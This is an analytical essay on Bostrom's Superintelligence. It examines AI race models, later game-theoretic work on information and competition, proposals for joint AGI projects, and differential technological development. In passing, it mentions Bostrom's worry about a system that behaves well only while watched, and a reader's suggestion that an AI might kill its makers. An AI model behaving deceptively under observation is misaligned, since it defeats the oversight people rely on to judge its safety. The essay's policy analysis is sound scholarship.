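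Bostrom also writes that more competitors mean more risk "in every scenario", but the 2013 report contains an exception. When teams know only their own capabilities and μ is large, adding teams makes the race safer (see the last two rows of the table). In this version, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. At maximum enmity, five teams are safer than two once μ exceeds about 7.3. Armstrong and colleagues did not recommend splitting up teams to reduce risk, because the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

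The last lesson is that a race gets more dangerous with each increase in information. Bostrom calls the models "unequivocal" on this point, but the report's own analysis is more qualified. Teams are always safest knowing no capabilities, not even their own, but whether it is worse for them to know all the capabilities or only their own depends on the other conditions. At μ = 1 and enmity 0.5, the risk with two teams is 56% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both.

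This happens because a leader whose capability is public cuts corners only if the runner-up is within *e* of it, and lower enmity makes such a close race less likely. Weak teams with private knowledge cut corners no matter how far away their rivals are. At high values of μ, private knowledge becomes safer because the race is then risky only if every team is weak, whereas with public knowledge it is risky whenever the top two are close. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested more sharing when capability matters little and enmity is low, and more secrecy in the opposite conditions. They added that secrecy can destroy the trust that agreements need.

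The case for assuming that teams don't know their own abilities rested on the AI research of the time, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which route led there. The assumption may still seem unrealistic, since most organizations know something about their own abilities. The case for it also weakens as a technology matures and developers learn which methods work.

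### Is safety only a cost?

In *Superintelligence 28*, the online reading group's March 2015 post on collaboration, Katja Grace questioned the wording of Bostrom's Box 13. Bostrom describes each team's performance as its capability minus a penalty for its precautions. If safety were only a penalty, she wrote, nobody would invest in it even without competition. In reality, the winner benefits from its own precautions because it gains nothing by taking over a ruined world. She thought competing teams would often choose less safety than they wanted but not give it up entirely.

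Her point corrects the box's summary more than it corrects the model. In the 2013 report, the value of winning equals the winner's safety level, so teams with different capabilities always keep some precautions. Teams drop all precautions only when their capabilities are equal (μ = 0), the case the box presents as the worst.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments Grace included in the post, doubted more broadly that safety and capability work against each other. He thought many AI researchers might care about safety, citing the number and quality of signatories to a recent open letter. Consumers might also prefer ethical companies, and solving safety problems might be commercially useful at each stage. If the field moved towards systems that work closely with people over long periods, safety work might make the products better.

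The model's prediction of a dangerous race depends on its starting assumption that precautions slow teams down enough. If each unit of safety lowers a team's score by only *k* points, cutting safety gains the team less ground, and the equilibrium for ignorant teams becomes *s* = μ/(*ken*). In the example with two teams, halving this penalty raises *s* from 0.5 to 1 and removes the risk. If safety improves performance, every team always chooses complete safety.

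Some precautions slow a developer down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a firm that delays a release for extra testing and risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. Other safety work pays for itself, since a product that follows instructions sells better. But Bostrom's main worry was a system that behaves well only while people are watching it. Customers couldn't tell such a system from a safe one, so they would not pay more for the safe one. Brundage's argument is therefore stronger for ordinary faults than for the control problem.

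One reader replied that effort matters most where incentives don't already favour safety, which is similar to Bostrom's reasoning in his advice to activists. This doesn't answer Brundage's question of how common such cases are.

Brundage also thought the model was probably too simple to fit a real race. Competition in AI involves markets, states and combinations of the two, and he believed such a race was already under way. He saw the model as mainly useful for testing assumptions and encouraging richer models. He thought it was a mistake to analyse "AI" as a single thing, because the field could pursue many kinds of system and the urgency of cooperation would depend on which it chose.

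### What if developers share their work?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom applied the idea of a tightening race to publication. He considered what would happen if developers released more of their source code, algorithms, data, safety methods and goals. OpenAI, named for openness, had recently launched. Its co-founder Elon Musk had argued that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible.

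Bostrom expected that a developer who chose to be somewhat more open would do some good in the short and medium term, mainly by spreading useful technology faster. He was concerned about the period just before superintelligence. If all developers had the same algorithms, they would differ only in computing power and data, so more of them would be near the front and the leader's margin would shrink.

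In a close race, a leader who pauses to make its AI safe may lose the lead. If the safety work takes six months after the rest of the system is finished, a less careful team may overtake it in that time. The more teams compete, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. A small lead also rules out precautions that weaken the system. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable lead can use it, perhaps temporarily while looking for a better method.

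Bostrom gives no probabilities, but the 2013 formula shows how the two effects of openness might combine. Two ignorant teams with μ = 2 and full enmity choose complete safety. If shared code halves the spread in capability and lets two more teams join, safety falls to 0.25 and the risk of disaster rises to 75%.

Openness could also speed up AI development and leave less time to prepare. Bostrom expected safety researchers to publish most of their work anyway, so a general move towards openness would help them less than it helped everyone else. He was more favourable to openness about safety methods and goals. He also liked partial openness that would let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans, which a developer can allow without giving competitors its code.

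Sharing does make it harder for one developer to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, as Musk argued. But openness doesn't necessarily prevent a small group from taking control, since small teams rely on published work. Openness favours the rich and powerful only if computing power is the main obstacle.

Bostrom doubted that many competing AIs would keep each other in check, as some people hoped, because systems built from the same published code could all have the same flaw. He also observed that competition among modern humans had done little to help the other human species that once lived alongside them. He concluded that whether openness was desirable overall depended on complex trade-offs, and he did not settle the question for every type of openness.

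### Does information still increase the risk?

Later models have changed the lesson about information most. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the structure of the 2013 race for two states but dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their version, a state's chance of winning is

e^(*mk*₁)/(e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

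where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' capabilities minus their safety levels, and e is here the mathematical constant. The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows without limit it becomes the 2013 model. At *m* = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm that the race is at least as safe when states don't know their own capabilities as when each knows only its own. In their main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private when *m* is above 6, and safer when it is below. Two states that know they are close will abandon safety if a tiny lead decides the race. If luck plays a larger part, cutting corners gains them much less, so they become more careful. States that know only their own capabilities adjust more slowly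 as the role of luck grows.

The race becomes more dangerous if the loser's precautions also matter, for example because both states run dangerous tests before either finishes. Each state's precautions slow only itself, while its rival gets part of the benefit. In the two-team example, the safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.25 if both states' precautions count equally, enmity is at its maximum and the highest score always wins.

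The paper illustrates its results with historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961 the Americans had built 40 and learned that the Soviets had 4, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The missile race was close to Bostrom's race against an imaginary rival, and better information might have prevented it. The satellite race is the paper's example of the opposite effect. Sputnik showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind, and they hurried to catch up.

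These cases make the mechanisms easier to understand, but they are weak tests of the model. The authors chose and classified the cases, and the danger in the missile case came from a large build-up of weapons, not from careless engineering.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe modelled a race that develops over time. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, and each can see how much the other knows. In every period, each state chooses whether to deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both.

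In this model, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, tends to wait. A hostile state that is slightly behind may gamble, because it can win only by cutting corners. If it catches up, it has less reason to gamble and the danger falls. In the 2013 model with public information, by contrast, the danger is greatest when the top teams are level.

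Stafford and colleagues also find that safety improvements can make a race more dangerous. In one example with low enmity, neither state uses the most powerful version available to it if doing so carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, but both always use it if the chance is below about 17%. Reducing the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the overall danger of the race, though further improvements would eventually make it safer again. This result concerns the safest equilibrium in each case, so real states might do worse.

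### When rivals can respond

The teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, so no team can slow down and wait to see whether its rivals follow. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study a race in which firms can respond to each other. Two firms develop a technology whose danger grows as it advances, and each can stop permanently. If the danger is high enough compared with the extra profit, each firm wants to stop if the other does.

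Better information about when a rival stops makes this race safer. If the firms see each other stop immediately, they stop at or before a definite point. If the news travels too slowly, a firm that stops alone may wait a long time for its rival to follow, so both can end up racing forever, in which case disaster is certain.

Being able to observe a rival does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival might never stop. With little trust, both race until disaster, whatever they can observe. With moderate trust, slightly faster news of whether the rival has stopped can make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Once the news is fast enough, stopping works again.

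Their other model lets firms slow down and speed up again. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose a speed between 0 and 1 while safety research advances at a constant speed *g*. Disaster can strike only when the more capable firm's system is ahead of safety, and it ends both firms' profits. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate that can be written as *a*. If they move together at the speed of safety research, their profits grow at *ga*. When the hazard is constant, they do at least as well moving together if

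hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)*a*

Suppose racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at half the maximum speed. Racing together is then more profitable unless the chance of disaster is at least about 5% a year. The firms tolerate such a high risk because they count only their own lost profits. They would be more willing to slow down if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

Firms that prefer moving together may still race, because each is tempted to get ahead. At low levels of hazard, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or restrain each other, depending on what each expects the other to do. At high levels, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can develop systems internally for some time before anyone else sees them, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The gap between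 AI firms' public and internal capabilities therefore matters, and the paper concludes that transparency about internal systems is important.

The 2013 warning about information applies most clearly to a single, decisive contest in which a team can respond to what it learns only by cutting its own precautions. A real race may combine features of single and repeated contests. Firms can watch and respond to each other's releases for years, but a firm that expects to win a decisive strategic advantage next month may no longer care about keeping its rival's trust.

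### More firms and more money

The lesson about the number of teams has held up better. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). If the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe on reaching AGI rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it makes the arrival safer or more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above that critical number.

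Competition can also slow firms down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also hold back so that a rival does the risky experimenting and everyone learns from the result. Waiting makes sense only if the firm can still benefit from coming second, and it may not be able to if the first superintelligence gives its makers control of the future, as Bostrom feared.

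### How people behave in races

All these models assume that competitors calculate their interests correctly. Experiments can test whether people behave that way. In a game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) takes from earlier work by Domingos and Han, two players act as companies over an unknown number of rounds. A safe move advances a company by 1 step at a cost, and an unsafe move advances it by 1.5 steps but adds to its risk of a setback. The company that has gone furthest at the end wins a prize, or the two share it if they tie. Only the winner or tied winners then face the risk of a setback.

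In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which tested a race of this type, participants responded both to their opponent's last move and to their own position. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe moves, and their attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. This supports Bostrom's remark in Box 13 that a team which learns it has fallen behind will cut back on safety. The experiment is less informative about catastrophe, because its players could lose only a prize, while the loser of a real race would share in any disaster the winner caused.

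Executives of leading AI companies have described a similar problem. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to make.

These statements fit two different situations. In the 2013 model, both teams would welcome an agreement on complete safety, but either could gain by breaking it, so it would need enforcement. In *Racing to Ruin*, if the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop once it knows the other has stopped, and reliable monitoring could be enough. An executive would have good reason to publicly endorse a joint pause in either situation, so the statements are weak evidence about which one the companies are in.

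## What was collaboration between projects supposed to achieve?

On page 249 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists what rival projects would gain by working together. They would hurry less and could invest more in safety. They would avoid violent conflict, share ideas about the control problem, and probably distribute the benefits of a successful superintelligence more widely.

The first two benefits follow from the race model. If all the teams merge, nobody is left to beat, and the merged team has no reason to cut its precautions.

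However, a project can be reckless even without a rival. Bostrom notes that a project with little concern for the far future will behave in some ways as if it were racing, because it will accept a higher risk of catastrophe for an early gain (p. 302). Merging two such projects would not make them more patient. Conversely, a team that thinks its competitors are too misguided to succeed can slow down without an agreement (p. 303).

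Exchanging ideas also has a drawback, because collaborators would tell one another how to make systems more capable as well as how to control them. Bostrom thought the net effect might be only a slight gain in the research community's collective intelligence (p. 302). He also granted that collaboration could harm safety by speeding up progress (p. 253).

A joint project can keep the peace only among its members, so the benefit depends on who joins. A powerful state outside it would face one strong rival instead of several weaker ones, and might be more tempted to attack.

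### Why more sponsors should mean wider sharing

Bostrom argues that projects with many sponsors would, on average, share their gains more widely, though he concedes that a small project run by an altruist could share its gains with everyone (pp. 249–250). Sponsors presumably want at least a fair share for themselves, so more people benefit when there are more sponsors. A larger group also means more outsiders have a friend or relative inside, and it is more likely to include someone who wants to benefit everybody. It is also more likely to work under public oversight, which makes it harder for a few programmers or investors to take everything.

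He adds that if 90% of all people are already inside the collaboration, they need to give up no more than 10% of their holdings to bring everyone else up to their own level. In general, a group that contains a fraction *f* of humanity and holds all the gains must give up 1 − *f* of them to make everyone equal, so a country with 4% of the world's people would give up 96%. The narrower the group, the larger the share it must give up, and the more outsiders need its generosity.

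The other reasons have limits too. One altruist among thousands of sponsors may be outvoted. Public oversight by a single government might let one nation keep the gains, and in some countries a political elite or a few officials could keep the gains from their own citizens. Bostrom thought this would be worse than an outcome in which unaccountable altruists made sure that everyone benefited (pp. 302–303).

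### Could collaboration beforehand reduce it afterwards?

Bostrom also considers how collaboration before superintelligence would affect collaboration after it (pp. 251–253). He assumes that humanity has solved the control problem, since otherwise the question may hardly matter. He thinks more collaboration afterwards would generally be good. Without it, rival powers might fight wars or start new technology races, and economic competition and rapid population growth might push incomes down to subsistence. If the first transition produced only brain emulations, a second race to build more advanced AI might follow, and it could again leave too little time to solve the control problem.

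If takeoff is slow and no project wins outright, early collaboration probably helps later collaboration, because the partners already know each other, may keep working together, and have had more chances to influence events.

In a fast takeoff, more collaboration before the transition may lead to less of it afterwards. If the projects don't collaborate, one of them probably goes through the transition alone, gains a decisive strategic advantage and forms a singleton, which Bostrom counts as extremely collaborative by definition. A moderate amount of collaboration beforehand makes less collaborative outcomes possible. Several projects might time their progress so that they finish together and none can dominate. Or a group of nations might build one superintelligence between them but refuse to let it become a world government, and remain separate, competing states.

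Bostrom argues that the collaborators' foresight limits the paradox. If they can shape the outcome, they may allow a divided world only when they expect it not to lead to catastrophe. Early collaboration would then reduce later collaboration mostly in cases where this does no harm.

His own account of the atomic bomb casts doubt on this. Many people predicted a costly and dangerous arms race after 1945, but the wartime allies still failed to agree on international control. Governments may foresee a disaster and still be unable to prevent it, because each fears what the others would do with the power needed to stop it. A consortium of nations might refuse to create a singleton for the same reason.

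The paradox also depends on an unusual sense of "collaboration". A tyranny counts as a singleton, and Bostrom notes that there may be plenty of conflict at its lower levels (p. 303). A lone winner could therefore produce the most "collaboration" in this sense without consulting anyone. Some people might reasonably prefer a divided world to that outcome.

The possibility that a single project could win outright is still a concern. *AGI and World Government*, a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a large intelligence explosion in which the first successful project becomes a de facto world government. The note also considers other possibilities, such as competitors soon catching up or governments coordinating a global response.

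### From merging companies to isolating scientists

Collaboration can take place on several scales (p. 253). Competing AI teams can pool their efforts, companies can merge or buy stakes in one another, and states can set up a joint project. Merging reduces the number of teams, while buying stakes leaves them separate but gives each a reason to care about the others' success. In the simplest race model, halving the enmity between teams improves safety as much as halving their number.

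A joint project between states would need much tighter security than ordinary scientific collaboration. Bostrom suggests that its scientists might have to live in physical isolation until the work was finished, with one carefully vetted channel to the outside world. In 2014 he thought this level of security might be almost impossible to achieve, but that better lie detection and surveillance could make it feasible later in the century.

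Broad collaboration, he explains, means that many people have a say in the project's aims, so its staff could still be very small. In principle, all of humanity could sponsor a project through the United Nations General Assembly and employ a single scientist to carry it out. An endnote describes this scientist as "A PhD student" (p. 303).

With a tiny staff, fewer people could leak the project's secrets, but the sponsors would need to check what their scientist was doing. Delegates from nearly 200 countries couldn't do that themselves, so they would have to rely on inspectors with expertise similar to the scientist's, and the number of people with access would grow again.

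### Precedents and obstacles

Bostrom's precedents for collaboration are the International Space Station, the Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA, and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN. He calls them successful because they achieved at least some of their aims, but an endnote lists their problems (p. 276). The space station went far over budget and fell behind schedule, and the collider suffered major setbacks. The genome project seems to have moved faster because it had to compete with Craig Venter's private effort. International projects to generate power from nuclear fusion have disappointed despite massive investment, though perhaps because fusion is harder than people expected.

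The partners in all three successful cases mainly wanted to share costs, although the space station was also meant to improve relations between Russia and the United States. Bostrom expected a project with enormous security implications to be harder to organize (p. 86). A country that thought it could succeed alone might prefer to do so. Another might stay out for fear that its partners would use the shared discoveries in a secret national project.

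His diplomatic cases show how hard it is to trust an offer to share. The Baruch plan of 1946 would have placed uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology under an international agency, and the United States would have given up its temporary monopoly on the bomb. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that none of them could block action against its own violations. Stalin refused because he saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies.

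At the Reykjavik summit of 1986, President Reagan offered to share the technology of his planned missile defence system with the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted steep cuts in nuclear weapons but thought the offer was a trick. He did not believe that the Americans would share their most advanced military research when they wouldn't even share their technology for milking cows. Bostrom observes that mistrust was enough to defeat the proposal, whether or not Reagan was sincere.

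In both cases the country with the technological lead made the offer and its rival turned it down. Bostrom elsewhere worries that a project close to success will have little reason to join a collaboration. These cases suggest the frontrunner's willingness may not be enough, because the followers must also believe it will keep its word after it wins.

Allies kept secrets from each other during the Second World War. The United States worked on the atomic bomb with Britain and Canada but hid it from the Soviet Union. Britain told the Americans, but not the Soviets, that it had broken the German Enigma code. Yet American leaders thought Britain was holding back, because the US Navy's code-breaking unit had apparently ignored an invitation to learn all of Britain's methods and hadn't told its superiors about the offer. Britain warned Stalin of the coming German invasion, but he refused to believe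 it, partly because the British would not reveal how they knew (p. 276). Bostrom concludes that countries may need a close and trusting relationship before they can collaborate on a technology this important.

Bostrom thought international coordination would be more likely if global institutions grew stronger, if people appreciated the importance of an intelligence explosion well in advance, and if governments could monitor every serious project. He thought a joint project could still work without full monitoring (p. 86). With enough resources, it would have a good chance of finishing first, especially if its rivals had to stay small and secret to avoid detection. That advantage assumes that governments can at least detect large rivals and that small ones are slower.

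### Would such a project work well?

In *Superintelligence 28*, Miles Brundage pointed out that many of Bostrom's proposals depend on low recalcitrance. A highly secretive international effort makes less sense if building AI is a long series of small steps. He thought recalcitrance might well be low but said this wasn't obvious, so he wanted proposals for other cases too.

Bostrom's account of takeoff helps explain why this matters. If a few insights are enough to start an explosion, one leak could let a rival overtake the joint project, and isolation may be worth the trouble for a year or two. If progress takes decades, a leaked result gives away only a small part of the lead, and few good scientists would agree to live in isolation for so long. Isolation also cuts the project off from outside help, and in the notes to chapter 4 Bostrom sets the world's contribution to a completely isolated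 project at about zero (p. 274). Before the crossover, a project that draws on the world's work can get most of its improvement from outside, so an isolated one might fall behind. Its scientists could read published research through the vetted channel, but they couldn't discuss their problems with anyone outside.

Another member of the reading group, a software developer, thought the best software came from small teams of elite programmers who know each other well, share an office and speak the same language fluently. An international collaboration sounded to this reader like the horror stories in books on software management, in which a huge project runs late, goes over budget and delivers something full of bugs. The reader worried that Bostrom had reasoned too much from first principles and talked too little with people who build software.

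The objection concerns the building team, and Bostrom didn't require that team to be large or multinational. The reader's alternative fits Bostrom's distinction between builders and sponsors. A core team in one place would write all the software, while outside teams studied it and looked for flaws. An outside team that found a bug could win the prestige of taking over the work. The reader said that a company writing software for the space shuttle had used a similar adversarial arrangement successfully. The outside teams would also gain expertise and add another layer of safety checks. However, several groups would then know how the system works, and Bostrom's isolation was supposed to prevent that kind of leak.

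One of Bostrom's endnotes gives a different reason to favour small projects (p. 300). If controlling a superintelligence is far harder than building one, and a project's ability depends little on its size, then small projects may be more likely to include one with the exceptional competence that control requires, provided they vary more in ability. For illustration, suppose large projects score 100 on average with a standard deviation of 5, small ones score 90 with a standard deviation of 15, and control requires a score of at least 130. A given large project then has about one chance in a billion of being good enough, and a given small one has about one in 260. The advantage disappears if the required score is modest. Even if it is high, nearly all the small projects fall short, so there would have to be some way to ensure that the rare competent one finished first.

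### The debate over a joint project in 2025 and 2026

A more recent proposal, Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), is much closer to cross-investment than to an isolated laboratory. One or more companies would develop AGI under a government's rules, while people, funds and governments around the world could buy shares. Bostrom describes the model as "basically the status quo", or rather as an ideal that the status quo partly approximates. He says he has no great conviction that it is best, but wants people to be able to compare it with the alternatives.

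| Model | Who would own or control it | Main difficulties Bostrom sees |
|---|---|---|
| "Manhattan Project" | One national government | Excludes most of the world and may concentrate power in the security state |
| "CERN" | Several governments together | Hard to protect from spies, slow to set up, perhaps too slow to compete |
| "Intelsat", after an intergovernmental satellite consortium | Governments, with votes roughly in proportion to investment and use | Gives private investors no stake to defend, and rivals can still build their own |
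| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide, under a host government's rules | The host might seize the company or restrict sales abroad |

Bostrom objects to a national project partly because of who would benefit. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people, so an American government project would leave out the other 95.8%. He compares the models by their Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. An American project would have a coefficient of about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. He estimates the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at around 0.90 to 0.92.

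That is a small difference, and the second figure describes shares in general. In June 2025 several leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were still private companies with far fewer owners. Control could also be distributed more unequally than profit. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote and others a thousand, and he suggests that the shares with the most votes could go to founders and other key parties.

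Investors would face a version of Gorbachev's problem, since they would have to trust the United States to respect their property once it became extremely valuable. Bostrom suggests legal protections, treaties, and data centres in several countries. Other governments might also hold cryptographic keys and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would shut down if too few messages arrived. He admits that a chance to buy shares wouldn't persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects at present. But it might make them race less hard, and it would give their wealthy citizens a reason to oppose sabotage.

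In the 2025 paper, Bostrom treats information security as a serious weakness of a CERN-style project, whose staff would come from all over the world and might have diplomatic protection. He doesn't revive the idea of isolating them. He adds that a joint project would not eliminate competitors on its own. The Soviet Union, for example, responded to Intelsat by building a rival network, Intersputnik. Only a binding agreement to stop all other projects would produce a monopoly, and he sees little political will for such an agreement. If that changed, he thinks countries might accept a single company open to investment from everyone, though he says some might prefer an intergovernmental project.

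Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) questions whether merging projects would reduce racing much. A single Western project would have no Western competitor, but its teams might still race each other, and governments could instead use regulation to restrain several separate companies. Competition also gives companies reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research. China might respond to a merger by speeding up, trying harder to steal the system or even blockading Taiwan. Pooling computing power could give the United States a larger lead and more time to pause, but bureaucracy could use up that time. If politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, stopping it might also be politically difficult.

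The note's main concern is concentration of power. When several companies compete to sell their systems, the public gets access, and the companies' experts can expose each other's abuses. A single project would have fewer constraints and closer ties to the government, which could make a coup or a permanent dictatorship easier. The note therefore concludes, with great uncertainty, that a merger would probably be harmful overall. Bostrom, by contrast, argued in 2014 that broad sponsorship would help prevent a small clique from taking the gains. But a merger can bring all the builders into one project without adding any sponsors.

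Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a coalition of democratic countries over a project run by the American government alone, because each member would limit the others' power. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are included because AI developers depend on their semiconductor industries. Members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project, and the project would hire one or more companies to do the work.

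The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could settle most questions alone. For major decisions, such as when to deploy a system or what goals to give it, it would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six founders. All the founders would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The founders are a much narrower sponsoring group than Bostrom's General Assembly. The proposal concedes that this is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it on the grounds that broader arrangements would probably be less feasible.

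The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise undertake. That could bring AGI sooner, which is the drawback of collaboration that Bostrom warned about in 2014. The proposal's justification is that a project with a large lead could pause for months when safety work was most valuable. This holds only if the lead is real and the members are willing to use it. China could join later but would not be a founder, and if it stayed out and kept pace, the larger training runs would have left everyone less time before AGI.

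Companies could also agree to slow down together without merging, as in the pause that Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei discussed in January 2026. Each company would keep its own system, staff and shareholders, so the agreement would be easier to negotiate than a joint project. It could provide more time for safety work, but it would not spread the gains, and each company would still need to know that its competitors were not secretly training larger models.

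## Can the order in which technologies arrive be steered?

If AI companies slowed down together, superintelligence would arrive later, but Bostrom also cared about which technologies would arrive before it. People who can't stop a dangerous technology may still be able to ensure that a defence against it exists first. Bostrom called this strategy differential technological development.

Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on existential risks, which are risks that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. He thought nobody could enforce a complete ban on a technology that had large commercial potential and needed neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if the banned technology were a tiny machine that copied itself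 in the wild. Governments could still affect how fast each technology developed, so Bostrom recommended trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and to speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biology, for example, vaccines and sensors should come before new weapons.

The practice is much older than the name. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at the Future of Humanity Institute, gives an early example in his book chapter *Differential Technology Development*. In China's Warring States period, the followers of the philosopher Mo Zi spread knowledge of defensive warfare to cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

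The principle of differential technological development in *Superintelligence* (p. 230) differs little from the 2002 version, except that it emphasizes existential risks, including natural ones, more. Bostrom's view of superintelligence changed more. In 2002 he listed it among the technologies worth promoting, because people would have to face its dangers eventually and it could help with other threats. In 2014 he gave strong reasons for wanting it later. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would now count building superintelligence as an example of the strategy. He wonders whether that judgment depends on which danger is in the news, since more people worried publicly about nanotechnology in 2002 and about superintelligence in 2024.

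### The futility objection

When a policymaker proposes to cut funding for risky research, scientists often reply that somebody else will do it anyway. Bostrom points out that almost nobody says this when a government proposes to increase funding, although the argument should work equally well (p. 229). Scientists may be biased in favour of research. Another explanation is national self-interest. If a technology brings its inventors a small benefit but does a larger harm to the whole world, a country that expects others to build it may take the benefit for itself.

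Bostrom assumes for the sake of argument that people will eventually obtain every important capability technology can offer, provided that research doesn't effectively cease. He calls this the technological completion conjecture. The futility objection doesn't follow from it. Research might cease, for instance because of an existential catastrophe. Even if it continues, funding can change when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context, all of which matter. A country that refuses to build a harmful device may delay it by ten years, and the world can use those years to prepare.

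How far the order of arrival can be steered depends on the technology. Sandberg notes that several inventors sometimes reach the same idea at about the same time because the preconditions are in place, and a single funder can do little about that. Other ideas, such as long-range signalling by semaphore, go undeveloped for a long time until someone invests in them.

### State risks and step risks

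Most of chapter 14 takes what Bostrom calls the impersonal perspective, which counts everyone equally no matter when they live. From this perspective, the speed of technological change matters mainly because it affects existential risk, and the effect depends on the kind of risk (pp. 233–234).

A state risk comes from remaining in a dangerous condition, so it builds up over time. Asteroids and rivalry between nuclear powers pose state risks to humanity. A step risk comes from making a transition and ends when the transition is complete. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, and running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. Bostrom thought that creating superintelligence in a fast takeoff might be a step risk, whose size would depend mostly on preparation.

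If the state risk is 0.1% a year and superintelligence carries a step risk of 30%, waiting ten years adds about 1% of state risk. That is worth accepting if the extra preparation brings the step risk below about 29.3%. If the state risk is 1% a year, the step risk has to fall below about 22.6%. Bostrom thought the existing state risk was low enough that a ten-year delay would add very little risk.

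Katja Grace reported an objection from Kenzi Amodei in *Superintelligence 27*, the reading group's March 2015 post on hardware and brain emulation. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, yet nobody has seen a sign of any civilization that spread through space. At least one step between a lifeless star and such a civilization must therefore be extremely hard. If that step lies in humanity's future, something probably destroys civilizations like this one. A superintelligence that colonizes space is unlikely to be the cause, because it would be as visible as its makers would have been. Other dangers would then be greater than Bostrom supposed, and delaying superintelligence would be riskier.

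Readers replied that an AI might kill its makers and never leave the planet, and that the known risks don't look deadly enough to explain why we see no alien civilizations. The hard step may also lie far in the past, perhaps at the origin of life. Amodei's argument is a reason to be less sure that delay does little harm, but it doesn't show how much harm delay would do.

Bostrom considered whether to make people more intelligent, which would speed up work on both AI and the control problem (pp. 233–236). Speeding up everything equally would change only when things happen. But he thought greater intelligence would help more with the control problem, which calls for foresight and theory, than with AI, which also advances through experiment. He therefore tentatively favoured enhancement. His argument is weaker if researchers must experiment on advanced systems to learn how to control them.

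### Should superintelligence come before nanotechnology?

Nanotechnology here means building things molecule by molecule, which might make new weapons or self-copying machines possible. Bostrom preferred superintelligence to come first, because superintelligence could reduce the risks of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology could do little about the risks of superintelligence (p. 231).

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and nanotechnology has a 10% chance. If AI comes first and goes well, it removes the danger from nanotechnology, so the total risk is 30%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces its 10% and then, if it survives, the 30% from AI:

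0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37

Developing nanotechnology before AI adds seven percentage points to the total risk. In general, the added risk is the nanotechnology risk multiplied by the chance of surviving AI, so the order matters less if AI is more dangerous. If the AI risk were 90%, the difference would be only one point.

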